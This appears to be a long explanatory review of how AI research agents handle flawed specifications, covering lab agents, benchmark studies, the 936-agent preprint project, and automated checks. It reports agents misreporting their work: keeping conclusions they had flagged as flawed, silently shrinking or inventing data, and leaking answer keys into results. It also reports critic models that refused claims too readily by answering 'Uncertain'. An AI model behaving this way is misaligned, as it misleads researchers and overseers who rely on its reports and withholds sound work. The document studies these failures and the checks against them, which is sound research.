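The task closest to a flawed request was a safety decision in which no candidate should have advanced, because none was active while sparing healthy tissue. Models gave the right answer in only 36% of runs. In some of the failed runs, they advanced a compound because it was active, or because it harmed tumours more than healthy tissue. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were each right in all three runs, while five of the 11 models were wrong every time. One task with three runs per model is weak evidence of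 which model is best, but the failures fit the pattern in the mechanics test, where several models answered impossible problems instead of rejecting them.

Across six decisions of this kind, about what to advance or prioritise, the models' ranking was almost unrelated to their ranking on the whole test, with a correlation of 0.08. Opus 4.8 came first overall but last on these decisions, passing 4 of 18 runs.

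Le and colleagues also kept a list of gaps in the evidence that should change a decision, such as toxicity tests in an unsuitable species or tissue samples taken only from animals that survived. An agent that proceeds despite such a gap carries out a flawed request as written. The researchers used the list to interpret failures, but did not separately report how often agents noticed the gaps.

### What a physical run uses up

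*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that an incorrect command in a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard. Even a safe experiment uses materials and laboratory time that a simulation does not. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days and held each sample at its top temperature for four hours. Only 30% of the recipes produced their target.

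Szymanski and colleagues traced three of the 17 failed targets to probable errors in the calculations that had made them look stable. One was YbMoO₄, which looked stable only because the database underestimated the stability of ytterbium oxide, a well-known competing compound. Changing the recipe could not fix that kind of error, but the lab's rule was to keep trying recipes until it ran out of them.

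Repeating a measurement does not always recover lost information either. In a chemistry experiment at the University of Toronto, an agent suspected that two samples had failed to transfer. The laboratory injected one of them into the instrument again and still got no usable data. For the drug measured on Monday, the agent would need fresh treated samples to repeat the comparison. If the originals were biopsies from before patients started treatment, nobody could take them again.

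These costs make a check before the first sample more valuable than one after the last. A person usually does this check. According to *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026), most self-driving laboratories, which use algorithms to choose experiments and robots to run them, still depend on a human to decide whether a proposed experiment is feasible and informative.

### Stopping rules and feasibility checks

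Ordinary software can make some of these checks if the agent writes its plan in a fixed format. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) recommends such structured protocols because a program can then enforce limits on feasibility, safety and scheduling. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes a gate that checks resources before a command reaches the equipment and shuts the experiment down safely after a timeout or a poor measurement. Its developers have not yet validated it systematically on hardware.

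The Toronto laboratory has tried similar checks on a real instrument. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, had an agent compare six oxidant systems for making a dye, using 28 small reactions on one plate. The agent chose which reaction to measure next and interpreted the results. A researcher first approved the objective, the measurement method, the number of injections and the wells the agent could use, then separately switched on its access to the instrument. Software checked every request against these limits and refused 12 in the first 52 minutes, including one from the agent to inject a sample before it had access.

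The agent also reported problems with its own data. It flagged the two failed transfers. For the weakest reactions, it found that an impurity contributed to the signal, so it reported the amount of dye as an upper bound. Organic chemists confirmed its interpretations. During one stretch of almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results without receiving a message from a researcher.

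The choice of objective also mattered. Two of the oxidant systems used up nearly all of the starting material but made little dye. If the objective had been to maximize conversion of the starting material, the agent could have picked one of them and met every limit. The people who set up the experiment avoided this by asking for the most dye.

The experiment did not properly test the stopping rule. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher asked for every reaction to be measured and raised the number of injections from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the change went into the records without going through the approval process. In later replays of the stored data, the agent measured the best reaction at about its seventh injection, compared with 14.5 on average for a random order. It identified the best reaction in every replay that allowed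 at least eight injections.

Each combination of oxidant and dose was tested in only one well, so a difference between two combinations could be due to the wells instead, just as the drug effect could be due to the day. The main result probably still holds, because the best reaction, which used potassium permanganate, gave at least 12 times as much signal as the best reaction with any other oxidant, and the measurement uncertainty was about 13%.

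These checks establish that the laboratory is able and allowed to run an experiment, but not that the experiment can answer the question. The Monday–Tuesday plan would pass them all, since it uses an approved method and stays within budget. A program could catch the flaw only if the plan listed each sample's treatment and day, and someone had written the program to compare the two.

Materials scientists have begun to develop feasibility checks for the science as well. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that three databases listed as stable or nearly stable, and only eight formed with a predicted ordered structure. Three of those eight were already known. Looking back, they found three properties they could have checked beforehand: a low predicted chance of disorder, stability against competing compounds in one particular database, and a structure whose atoms would not spontaneously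 shift to another arrangement. Eleven of the 34 targets had all three properties, including all eight that formed.

Using this filter would have avoided 23 failed attempts without excluding any successful ones. But the researchers chose the criteria after seeing the results, so the filter will probably do less well on new compounds. Disagreement between the databases was a simpler warning sign. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another. An agent could have flagged these contradictions before any melting began.

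Di Gianluca and colleagues also reported when their measurements could not show whether a sample was ordered or disordered. Two of their samples contained iron and cobalt, which differ by one electron per atom. Any X-ray signal of order between the two elements would have been at most 0.04% as strong as the main peak. They classified both samples as disordered but marked them in their results as possibly ordered.

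## What happens when later studies build on the result?

A flaw that one pipeline did not flag can end up in many studies, because later studies usually repeat a result without the assumptions behind it. Studies that share a flawed input also tend to agree with one another, and readers may take the agreement for confirmation. In human science, one such error lasted about five years, and another still appeared in new manuscripts more than half a century after a biologist exposed it. AI agents write studies much faster than people and often run on the same few models, but they can keep complete records and rerun an analysis with little effort.

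### How a result loses its assumptions

In the supernova fit, an agent reported H₀ = 69.99 ± 0.34 from data whose makers had assumed a value of 70. The agent's code names the data file, so a careful reader could look up what the distances in it assume. Later copies of the number would be accurate but leave out more of what it depends on. A paper would probably give the number and the name of the dataset, and its abstract perhaps only the number. A database of H₀ measurements might have columns for the value, the uncertainty and the source, but none for assumptions built into the input.

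Abstracts can lose qualifications even when one agent writes the whole paper. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports on 552 abstracts with null results by AI agents. In 68% of them, the agent treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. Suppose an experiment estimates an effect of 3 units with a standard error of 2. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 7, so the data are consistent with both no effect and an effect of 6. A later agent that reads "the treatment has no effect" in the abstract may leave the treatment out of its own design.

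The same thing can happen in an agent's memory, the notes it saves for later tasks. Suppose an agent guesses the missing speed in the cylinder problem and saves the note "a 1 cm cylinder sheds vortices". Another agent that uses the note to design a support for the cylinder will plan for vibration, even if the water is actually moving too slowly to cause any.

When several explanations fit the data, a paper may also present only one. *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models* argues that language models make this more dangerous because they tend to reduce many equally good explanations to one.

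Agents have been able to share results for some time. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built *AgentRxiv*, a server where groups of agents upload reports and retrieve those of other groups. Ordinary preprint servers also make papers available to any agent that can search them. *Traxia* (2026) compares the main preprint server for machine learning to a filing system, with no way to verify claims or detect contradictions.

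### Why studies can agree on a wrong value

Suppose five groups fit H₀ to the same supernova distances, each with its own software. All five will get about 70, because the distances were calculated using that value. If someone averages the five results as if they were independent measurements, the stated uncertainty falls from 0.34 to 0.34/√5, or about 0.15.

More generally, suppose the error in each of K studies has a part they all share, with variance s², and an independent part, with variance v. The variance of their average is

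s² + v/K

More studies reduce only the second term. If the two parts are equally large, a hundred studies are worth about two independent ones.

Replications can mislead in the same way. Suppose a replication succeeds 90% of the time if a claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Each independent success then multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 9, and three successes multiply them by 729. But if a flaw in the data makes the claim look true, replications that reuse those data will succeed about 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true, so their success should not change the odds.

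The shared input can also be a program, a definition or the language model itself. Two agents running on the same model may fill a gap with the same guess without exchanging any files. A reader can check whether studies are separate evidence by asking if each could have come out differently had the shared input been wrong. The five supernova fits could not have, but the analysis by Wu and colleagues that added distances from galaxy clusters could, and its H₀ was well below 70.

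### Two precedents in human science

In 2001 Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published the structure of MsbA, a bacterial transporter protein, based on X-ray data. The Scientist reported that the group used this structure and the same in-house software in four more studies, published through 2005. The software had inverted the data, which made the structures wrong. Because all five studies relied on the software, their agreement was not evidence that it worked.

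The error came to light in 2006, when Kaspar Locher of ETH Zurich published the structure of a similar protein. According to the blog post *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions*, a helix in his structure was rotated 180 degrees relative to Chang's. Chang, Roth and colleagues (2006) retracted their three papers in *Science* that December. According to *A Scientist's Nightmare* (2006), two of their papers in other journals also contained wrong structures. By then the first structure was about five years old, and other papers had cited the five studies 729 times.

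Misidentified cell lines have affected far more papers. Biologists experiment on standard cell lines, which they can grow indefinitely. The first human line was HeLa, taken from a cervical cancer in 1951. HeLa cells can contaminate other cultures and replace the original cells. In 1967, Stanley Gartler showed that HeLa had replaced 18 other lines. Walter Nelson-Rees later found HeLa in more than 40 supposedly unique cultures, according to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*.

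*The ghosts of HeLa* (Horbach and Halffman, 2017) found 32,755 articles that reported research on misidentified cells of all kinds, and estimated that half a million other papers cite them. Many of the citing papers may not depend on the faulty result. But *Cell line authentication* notes that the count of articles is probably too low, because the search covered only titles, abstracts and keywords, where the names of cell lines seldom appear. It also describes HEp-2, a supposed throat-cancer line that consists of HeLa cells. More than 50 years after Gartler's discovery, the *International Journal of Cancer* still received manuscripts that treated HEp-2 as throat cancer. Another researcher counted 1,036 articles with the same mistake.

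Chang's group withdrew its papers, which gives later readers a warning. But most of the papers on misidentified cells are still in circulation without one, so new authors keep finding precedents for the mistake.

### 936 agents on one preprint server

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues released on 19 November 2026, reports a large test of how agents behave when they can read and review each other's work. According to Maier, the project grew from one laboratory to five and then 35. People set up the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents posted 936 studies with code and data to a shared server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. Most of the experiments trained or examined small language models, so other agents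 could check the results by running code.

Agents often corrected themselves in public. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents did so before publication, 32 times in total and often within hours of announcing a result. Nobody knows how many wrong claims remained, so we can't tell what share of their errors the agents caught. Agents also published many negative results, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

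In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal whose editor and referees were agents. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Referees who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The editor said these referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

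Reading and running the code worked much better. While the referees were unavailable, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

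A guest editor then turned 276 criticisms by referees into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Sina's *刚刚，alphaXiv甩出AI Agent专属预印本服务器* (2026) reports that the criticisms concerned 43 sets of papers. 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones overturned the main conclusion. Several criticisms may concern the same paper, so these figures don't give the share of papers that were wrong. But the referees' labels were unreliable, since about half of the major criticisms left the conclusion standing and a fifth of the minor ones overturned it.

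Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) led with the finding that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans' but less novel. The rigour scores deserve little weight, because two language models assigned them after reading only the text, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replication.

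The project also provides little evidence about how far a flaw spreads from study to study. Maier notes that chains of citations among the agents were no longer than chance would predict. Twelve weeks may have been too short for many studies to build on one another.

### Can a link from a number to its file expose a wrong question?

The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. According to Sina, 93.8% of the 23,811 statistics that the researchers could trace to a field in the raw data matched exactly. Most of the rest differed because of rounding, scaling or sign conventions, and the researchers found no invented values among them. This is a strong result because readers of an ordinary paper must trust that the numbers came from the experiment.

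A reported number can match the output file even if the experiment addressed the wrong question. The supernova agent's 69.99, for example, would match. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes invented numbers from real ones that an agent reports for the wrong experiment, metric or run. A ledger may miss some of the misreported real numbers. The table adds two faults that are less directly related to the number.

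| Fault | Would the number match a file? | How to find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invented the number | No | Check the ledger |
| The number belongs to another run | Yes, if the ledger links to that run | Compare the file's label with the claim in the paper |
| The code does not do what the paper describes | Yes | Read the code |
| The data cannot answer the question | Yes | Ask what else could have produced the same number |

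The prompt that gave away the functions belongs partly in the last row. No accuracy score from that experiment could show that the model had discovered anything. The agent editor found the problem by comparing the code with the claim; checking the number against its file would have missed it. Similarly, in *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system that writes papers from research files, ordinary code checks whether a number can be recomputed, while agents judge whether a claim stays within its evidence.

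Agents in the 936-agent project were weakest at that second kind of judgement. Their journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. In one case, agents received thousands of error messages for sending too many requests, then plotted the errors as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Every point on such a plot could match its file even though the interpretation was wrong.

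### Right results with wrong explanations

A result can be correct under the conditions the agent tested and still mislead anyone who uses it under different ones. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) studied this with Geant4, a program that simulates how particles pass through matter. A coding agent had to find out whether the arrival times of photons at a simulated light detector buried in ice could distinguish muons from electrons.

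A muon travels in a straight line, and one part of its track sends a sharp burst of light towards the detector, with a few stragglers behind it. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. One good measure is the fraction of photons that arrive within a short time W of the first:

f(W) = (number of photons with tᵢ − t_first < W) / (total number of photons)

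With W = 1 nanosecond and the particle passing 10 metres from the detector, this fraction was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the task 20 times, with prompts ranging from an open question to the full formula. In four attempts, its result held up under the conditions it presented as evidence, but its own data contradicted the physics it used to explain the result. Two Gemini 2.5 models did the same in three of eight attempts. The *Position* abstract on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference whose workshop accepted the paper, gives four of eight. The full paper counts three and treats another as an ordinary failure, because the claimed result did not hold up when Eulig recomputed it.

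Three of the Claude agents independently made the same mistake of using the first 20–25% of each event's own time range instead of a fixed time W. Muons produce the sharper burst, but the agents concluded that electrons do, because at 10 metres 92% of electron photons and 69% of muon photons fell in this window. Electron events had about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretched the time range so much that most of the others fell in its first quarter. At 25 metres, both particles left only about four photons, and the difference disappeared.

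These agents said that their measure weakened with distance. But the measure depends on the number of photons, so a team with a less sensitive detector could lose the signal even at 10 metres and would not know to expect this from the caveat about distance. Another agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, advised treating events with a wide spread of arrival times as muons. At 10 metres, its own data showed a wider spread for electrons, so anyone who applied the rule there would have selected mostly electrons.

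Such results are riskier to reuse than plain errors because repeating the analysis under the same conditions gives the same answer, which seems to confirm the explanation. Later researchers then rely on the explanation to decide where else the result should hold. All five agents that received the formula used it correctly, so the original task was sound and the mistakes were step errors. When another study takes the explanation as its starting point, those mistakes become a flaw in that study's specification.

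Eulig proposes using the agent's explanation to predict what should happen under a condition the agent did not use as evidence, then checking the prediction. This exposed four of the seven cases. The other three, which had the relative time window, required a comparison with a measure already known to work, which researchers on a new problem may not have. Eulig also designed both checks after classifying the cases, so the fact that they caught all seven is weak evidence of how many new cases they would catch.

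The study is small, one person classified the attempts, and the models are no longer the latest. *Solver to System* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different task, judging whether simulation code was physically valid. When Gemini 2.5 correctly identified faulty code, 21% of its justifications made false claims about the code and 31% mentioned none of the defects that made it faulty. Gemini 3.7 judged validity much better, with 93% accuracy before it ran anything, so newer agents may also give better reasons.

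### What AI changes

The number of studies a flaw reaches is roughly the rate at which studies reuse the result, multiplied by the time until someone finds the flaw. The five protein papers were cited about 140 times a year for five years. If agents reused a result ten times as fast, someone would have to find the flaw within about six months to keep the total the same, or sooner if the new studies were themselves reused.

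Production has become faster, with the 936 studies amounting to 78 a week. Gusev and Bernal Neira released everything their agents had produced without reviewing it. They argue that publishing only the reviewed part would hide the rest, and that institutions cannot adapt to what nobody discusses openly. They intend to seek peer review for the results that hold up. In the meantime, other people and agents can build on results that nobody has checked.

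Shared models may also make flaws harder to find. Locher could expose the error in Chang's structures because he had not used Chang's program. About two thirds of the 936 agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families had the same blind spots. Using different models only partly helps. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a test in which eight models from different families acted as reviewers. When they read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human reviewers' ratings. Torres's *No. 036* (2026) summarises a protein-design competition in which one team found that a separate reviewing agent helped but still shared assumptions with the agents it reviewed.

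Better records could make up for some of this. If every study logged its input files as well as its outputs, a search could list all the studies that reported H₀ from distances calculated with an assumed H₀. Horbach and Halffman had no such log, so they had to search titles and abstracts for the names of cell lines.

Easy re-running helps only if other people can repeat the check. Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, describes an anonymous audit of papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. Two AI agents repeated the analyses, a third checked the results, and the audit reported a number of problems. Zucman objected to it. The audit came without code or data, so readers could not check the agents' work.

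Rerunning an analysis, however many times, would not reveal some flaws. For example, rerunning the analysis in a paper on HEp-2 cells would reproduce its numbers, because the mistake is in the cells, and finding it requires testing the cells' DNA.

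## Can automated checks catch a flaw in the specification?

Automated checks can catch some flaws in a specification, but many only test whether the work matches the specification, not whether the specification makes sense. An agent that simulates exactly what the user asked for passes such a check even if the request was wrong.

A program that compared the result with each line of the specification would at least catch a contradiction. It would reject every simulation of the contradictory cylinder request, because none can match every line. A request that omits the speed is harder to catch, because simulations at 4 mm/s and 1 cm/s both match everything the user wrote. To catch the omission, the checker would need information from outside the specification, such as what the user wants the result for.

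### Agents find flaws and report the results anyway

The easiest check is to have an agent review its own work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens after such reviews. Its test, AutoResearchEval, has 100 tasks based on published papers in seven fields. An agent receives a summary of what researchers knew before the paper and what remained unexplained, but not the paper's method or result. It then plans a study, searches the literature, runs code, analyses the output, writes a report and reviews it. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted every task once, making 800 runs in total.

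In 660 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a severe flaw during its review and delivered the conclusion unchanged. One agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting heating and cooling loads, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network explained only about 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that more than 60% is typical. In its review, the agent called the finding "uninterpretable", yet the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

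In a chemistry run, Claude Opus 4.8 compared an energy difference of 2.0 kcal/mol with a control of exactly 0.0. Its review noted that the control had to be zero because of a symmetry in how the agent had sampled the molecules. The agent kept the comparison as its main result, and the task's automatic scoring gave it full marks.

In 420 runs (52.5%), an experiment did not test its stated hypothesis. For one task on heart disease, the published answer was a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups. The agent simulated patients with and without the disease but did not include when it developed, so no analysis of those data could give a hazard ratio. But the agent had not seen the published answer, so if the question did not make clear that timing mattered, the flaw was partly in the task.

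Fei and colleagues also found that a small early mistake damaged later work in 190 runs (23.8%), with partial signs of such cascading errors in another 134. In a weather-forecasting run, an agent divided by the number of latitudes (121) instead of longitudes (240) when averaging squared errors. This inflated every reported error by a factor of √(240/121), or about 1.41, so a true error of 26.9 metres became 37.9. The factor cancelled when the agent compared two forecasting systems, so the comparison looked fine and the agent's review missed the mistake.

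A judge agent running on Claude Opus 5 assigned these labels after examining each run's code, logs, data and report. Human experts also labelled 50 of the runs. Across all 45 types of failure, the judge and the experts agreed on 92.1% of the yes-or-no labels. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75. It rose to 0.83 when the researchers grouped the failures into four root causes. A model that read only the transcript, in a single call, reached 0.53 on the failure types and 0.62 on the root causes.

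The judge's instructions asked for 25 to 40 problems per run, and a program sent back analyses with fewer, which could have inflated the counts. But on the 50 comparison runs, the judge found 80.7% of the failures the experts marked, and 85.4% of its labels matched theirs. Its total was therefore about 5% lower than theirs (0.807/0.854 = 0.945). Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for each type of failure, and they have less confidence in labels about an agent's reasoning, including the one behind the 82.5%.

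### Noticing a flaw and acting on it

An agent that misses a flaw needs a different remedy from one that notices a flaw and leaves it in place. In AutoResearchEval, the agent's final review missed a fatal flaw in 502 runs (62.8%), and the agent noticed a flaw but left it in place in 82.5% of runs. At least 45% of runs therefore had both problems.

If an agent notices a flaw, the surrounding software (the harness) can force it to act. When a report's own review describes the result as uninterpretable, Fei and colleagues suggest that the harness refuse the report until the agent changes the result or the claim. They did not test this rule, which none of their eight systems had. They attribute the failures to the models rather than the harnesses, but their design can't separate the effects of the two, because six of the eight models ran in the same harness and no model ran in more than one.

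*OmniScientist* (2026) describes a research system with rules of this kind. At the end of each stage, ordinary code checks a list of conditions. If one fails, the agent gets the reason and must keep working until the code accepts the work or the agent runs out of steps. Over 36 runs, two thirds of the rejections were for drafts that treated a non-significant analysis as a finding. Only one was about the source of a number, which suggests that the agents seldom invented results.

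Automated checks can only test conditions that someone has written down in advance. They also can't act on an agent's warning unless it is in a form they can read. For example, a rule that read only the "solved" status would have missed Claude Fable 5.1's warnings in Yang and Wang's mechanics test. If the agent's output had a required field for defects in the specification, the software could act on what was reported there.

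None of this helps if the agent never notices the flaw. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) proposes having the agent that produced an analysis try to refute it by suggesting other explanations and running checks that should fail if the conclusion is wrong. A result would not count as complete until it included the best such attempt. For the supernova fit, a good attempt would be to shift all the distances slightly, which would show that H₀ depended on an assumption in the data.

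Unlike a general request to look for mistakes, the proposal requires the agent to produce a new calculation whose result could contradict its conclusion. It still depends on the agent identifying the right alternative, and a model that missed that alternative during the analysis may miss it again when acting as a critic.

### Separate critics can be too cautious or too permissive

A pipeline can give the review to a separate agent. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a study presented at ICML 2026, tested whether this reduces the number of false claims a pipeline accepts. It covered five language models and three kinds of task: verifying biomedical claims, interpreting synthetic statistical experiments and judging whether an idea is new.

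The main measure was the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted claims that are false:

FDR = false claims accepted / all claims accepted

Critics moved some models in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious and often answered "Uncertain", so their pipelines rejected or set aside many true claims. In many conditions these pipelines accepted no claims, which leaves the false discovery rate undefined because the formula divides by zero. GPT-5.4 became too permissive and accepted nearly every claim, with a false discovery rate of 0.75.

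If a critic accepts every claim, its false discovery rate equals the share of claims that are false. A rate of 0.75 from a critic that accepted nearly everything therefore suggests that about three quarters of the claims were false and the critic removed few of them. A critic that always answers "Uncertain" isn't useful either, because someone still has to check every claim.

Having a model repeatedly refine its own answer raised the false discovery rate in every model tested. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* concludes that pipeline design alone cannot remove these biases. Newer models may behave differently, and the study tested claims rather than specifications. But different models gave opposite results, so a team can't assume its critic works just because another team's did. The team could first test the critic on a mix of sound and deliberately flawed specifications, and count both the missed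 flaws and the false alarms.

### Reading the logs and code

A reviewer who sees only the finished paper cannot tell what the agent left out of it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much it helps to see the logs and code as well. It studied two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and looked for four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmark datasets, using test data in training, misusing performance measures, and picking results after seeing how they scored on the test data.

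The test for each fault used 200 projects, half of which had it. The model Gemini 2.5 Flash received instructions for detecting that fault and judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code. The table shows the share of faulty projects it caught and the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged.

| Fault | Paper alone: caught | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: caught | With logs and code: false alarms |
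|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused performance measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Results picked by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the model had an overall accuracy of 51%, little better than guessing. When looking for test data used in training, it flagged sound projects more often than faulty ones. Adding the logs and code raised its overall accuracy to 74%. Part of this gain may come from the study's design. The researchers created the cases with test data in training by editing the code and logs of existing projects, so the papers may have contained no trace of the change.

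Half of the projects in the test were faulty, but any one fault is probably less common in ordinary use. If only 10 of 100 projects had a fault, the model would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag 27 of the other 90. Fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right.

Logs are especially useful for finding silent repairs. In one run, Agent Laboratory evaluated its method on only part of the supplied data, and in another it made up a dataset to save time. The papers it wrote mentioned neither change. Kasirzadeh's summary of the study by Luo and colleagues mentions signs of peeking at test data, but the study found no evidence that Agent Laboratory or The AI Scientist v2 trained on such data. It did find that test scores influenced which results the systems reported. When Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores of five candidate results and left the other scores alone, The AI Scientist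 v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time, compared with 0% before.

Models have also done poorly at finding errors in papers written by people. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a test on 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. The best model, o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were among those 91. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still have to rely on the paper's description to judge what an experiment did.

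Luo and colleagues studied mostly step errors. Reading the logs would help with an ill-posed problem if the agent had changed or added something, because the change would appear in a command or input file. But if the agent carried out a flawed request exactly as written, the logs would show only that it had followed the request.

### Comparing the instructions with the code

An automated check can look for flaws in a specification by comparing documents that should agree. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, a tool that does this for tests of AI agents. It gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and computing environment, and asks it to find conflicts between them.

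The tool found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions specified a data file of heart recordings, but the reference solution read a different file. In another, the instructions required each drug's structure as a line of text, but the scoring program checked for the drug's name, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Both tasks had passed several rounds of human review.

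Tu and colleagues suggest that people miss such defects because they know their own solution too well. Someone who has always used a particular file or convention may not notice that the instructions leave it out. This could also explain why scientists' requests to agents are incomplete.

Fifty bioinformatics tasks that experts had reviewed separately give an estimate of the share of defects the tool finds. Five models together exactly matched 20 of the 24 problems the experts had identified, and checking all 50 tasks cost less than $15. The 12 confirmed defects can't provide this estimate because the researchers discovered them with the tool. The false-alarm rate is unknown because nobody established whether each of the tool's additional findings was a real defect.

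A new research question has no reference solution, but a pipeline often produces several versions of the specification that can be compared. In Sakana's system, an automated comparison of the original and altered scoring programs would have revealed the change that the researchers found only in a manual audit. The comparison could not have shown whether they wanted to allow the change, because they had not specified this in their prompt.

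### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Proof checkers catch almost all errors in the steps of a proof. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, mathematicians write a theorem as code, and a small trusted program called the kernel verifies every step of the proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to test AI models on 68 open conjectures from the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Its checker accepts a proof only if the statement is identical to a trusted copy, the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, and the kernel verifies it.

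An agent cannot silently repair a flawed statement by proving a slightly different theorem, because the checker would reject the proof. But the checker does not test whether the trusted copy of the theorem statement means what its author intended.

Suppose someone turned the contradictory cylinder request into a theorem stating that every flow with the given speed, diameter and viscosity, and a Reynolds number of 100, has a drag of 7 newtons per metre. No such flow exists, so the theorem has no counterexample, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Lean would also accept a proof that the drag is 8 newtons per metre. A separate check could catch the contradiction by requiring an example that satisfies all the conditions.

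AI has proved the easier version of an open problem in this way. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a November 2025 discussion on a forum for Lean users, Nguyễn (2025) reported that an AI system called Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 without help. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, replied that Erdős had asked two versions. Aristotle had proved the easier one, from two collections of problems published in 1997. The proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one, from a 1996 paper.

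The problem is to determine whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of several given bases. Adding up 1/(d − 1) for each base d must give at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. In the easier version, each base can also contribute its zeroth power, which is 1.

Allowing the 1s makes the proof short. Take the powers of all the bases in order of size, and let x be the next one. If the next unused power of a base d is dᵐ, then dᵐ is at least x, and the powers of d already used add up to

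1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1)

Adding this up over all the bases gives a total of at least x − 1. So if the powers used so far can make every whole number up to their total, adding x leaves no gap. Repeating this produces every whole number. Without the 1s, the totals are smaller and the argument fails at the start. For example, the powers 3, 4 and 7 cannot make 5 or 6.

Bloom speculated that Erdős may have had the harder version in mind and misstated it in 1997. If so, Aristotle correctly carried out a flawed request, and Lean correctly accepted the proof. Before Bloom replied, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the Lean statement was right. He also remarked on how short the proof was, and an unexpectedly easy solution to an old problem is a good reason to check the statement again.

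Other problems have been ambiguous too. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, covering seven problems. Only four of the seven were unambiguously solved. For one of the others, the answer depended on how "density" was defined. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and a third reading remained open.

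For their own test, Bloom chose among the possible readings of an ambiguous problem and reviewed the statements that AI had translated into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* says AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements. They passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warns that errors may remain and is seeking more experts to check the statements.

### When every agent gives the same "wrong" answer

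Comparing several agents' answers can expose a flaw in the program that scores them. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) gave three agents 41 kinds of electrical-engineering task, such as calculating fault currents or scheduling generators. A program recalculated the relevant quantities and scored each answer. The agents ran on different models and could not see the program.

In one task, the agents had to find a fault on a power line from sensors that register when fault current passes them. All three chose the same section, and the program marked them all wrong. Their answer matched the sensor readings and the pattern of customers' complaints, while the program's answer contradicted the readings.

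The program had an off-by-one error. Suppose current flows from a substation past sensor A and then sensor B. If the fault lies between A and B, the current passes A but not B, so only A registers it. The program treated the last sensor to register the current as the far end of the damaged section, so if only A had registered it, the program would have placed the fault before A.

The benchmark's own tests could not find this mistake because the reference solution used the same function as the scoring program, so the two agreed even though both were wrong. Trashchenkov now checks some of the scoring programs against answers worked out by hand from the governing formulas.

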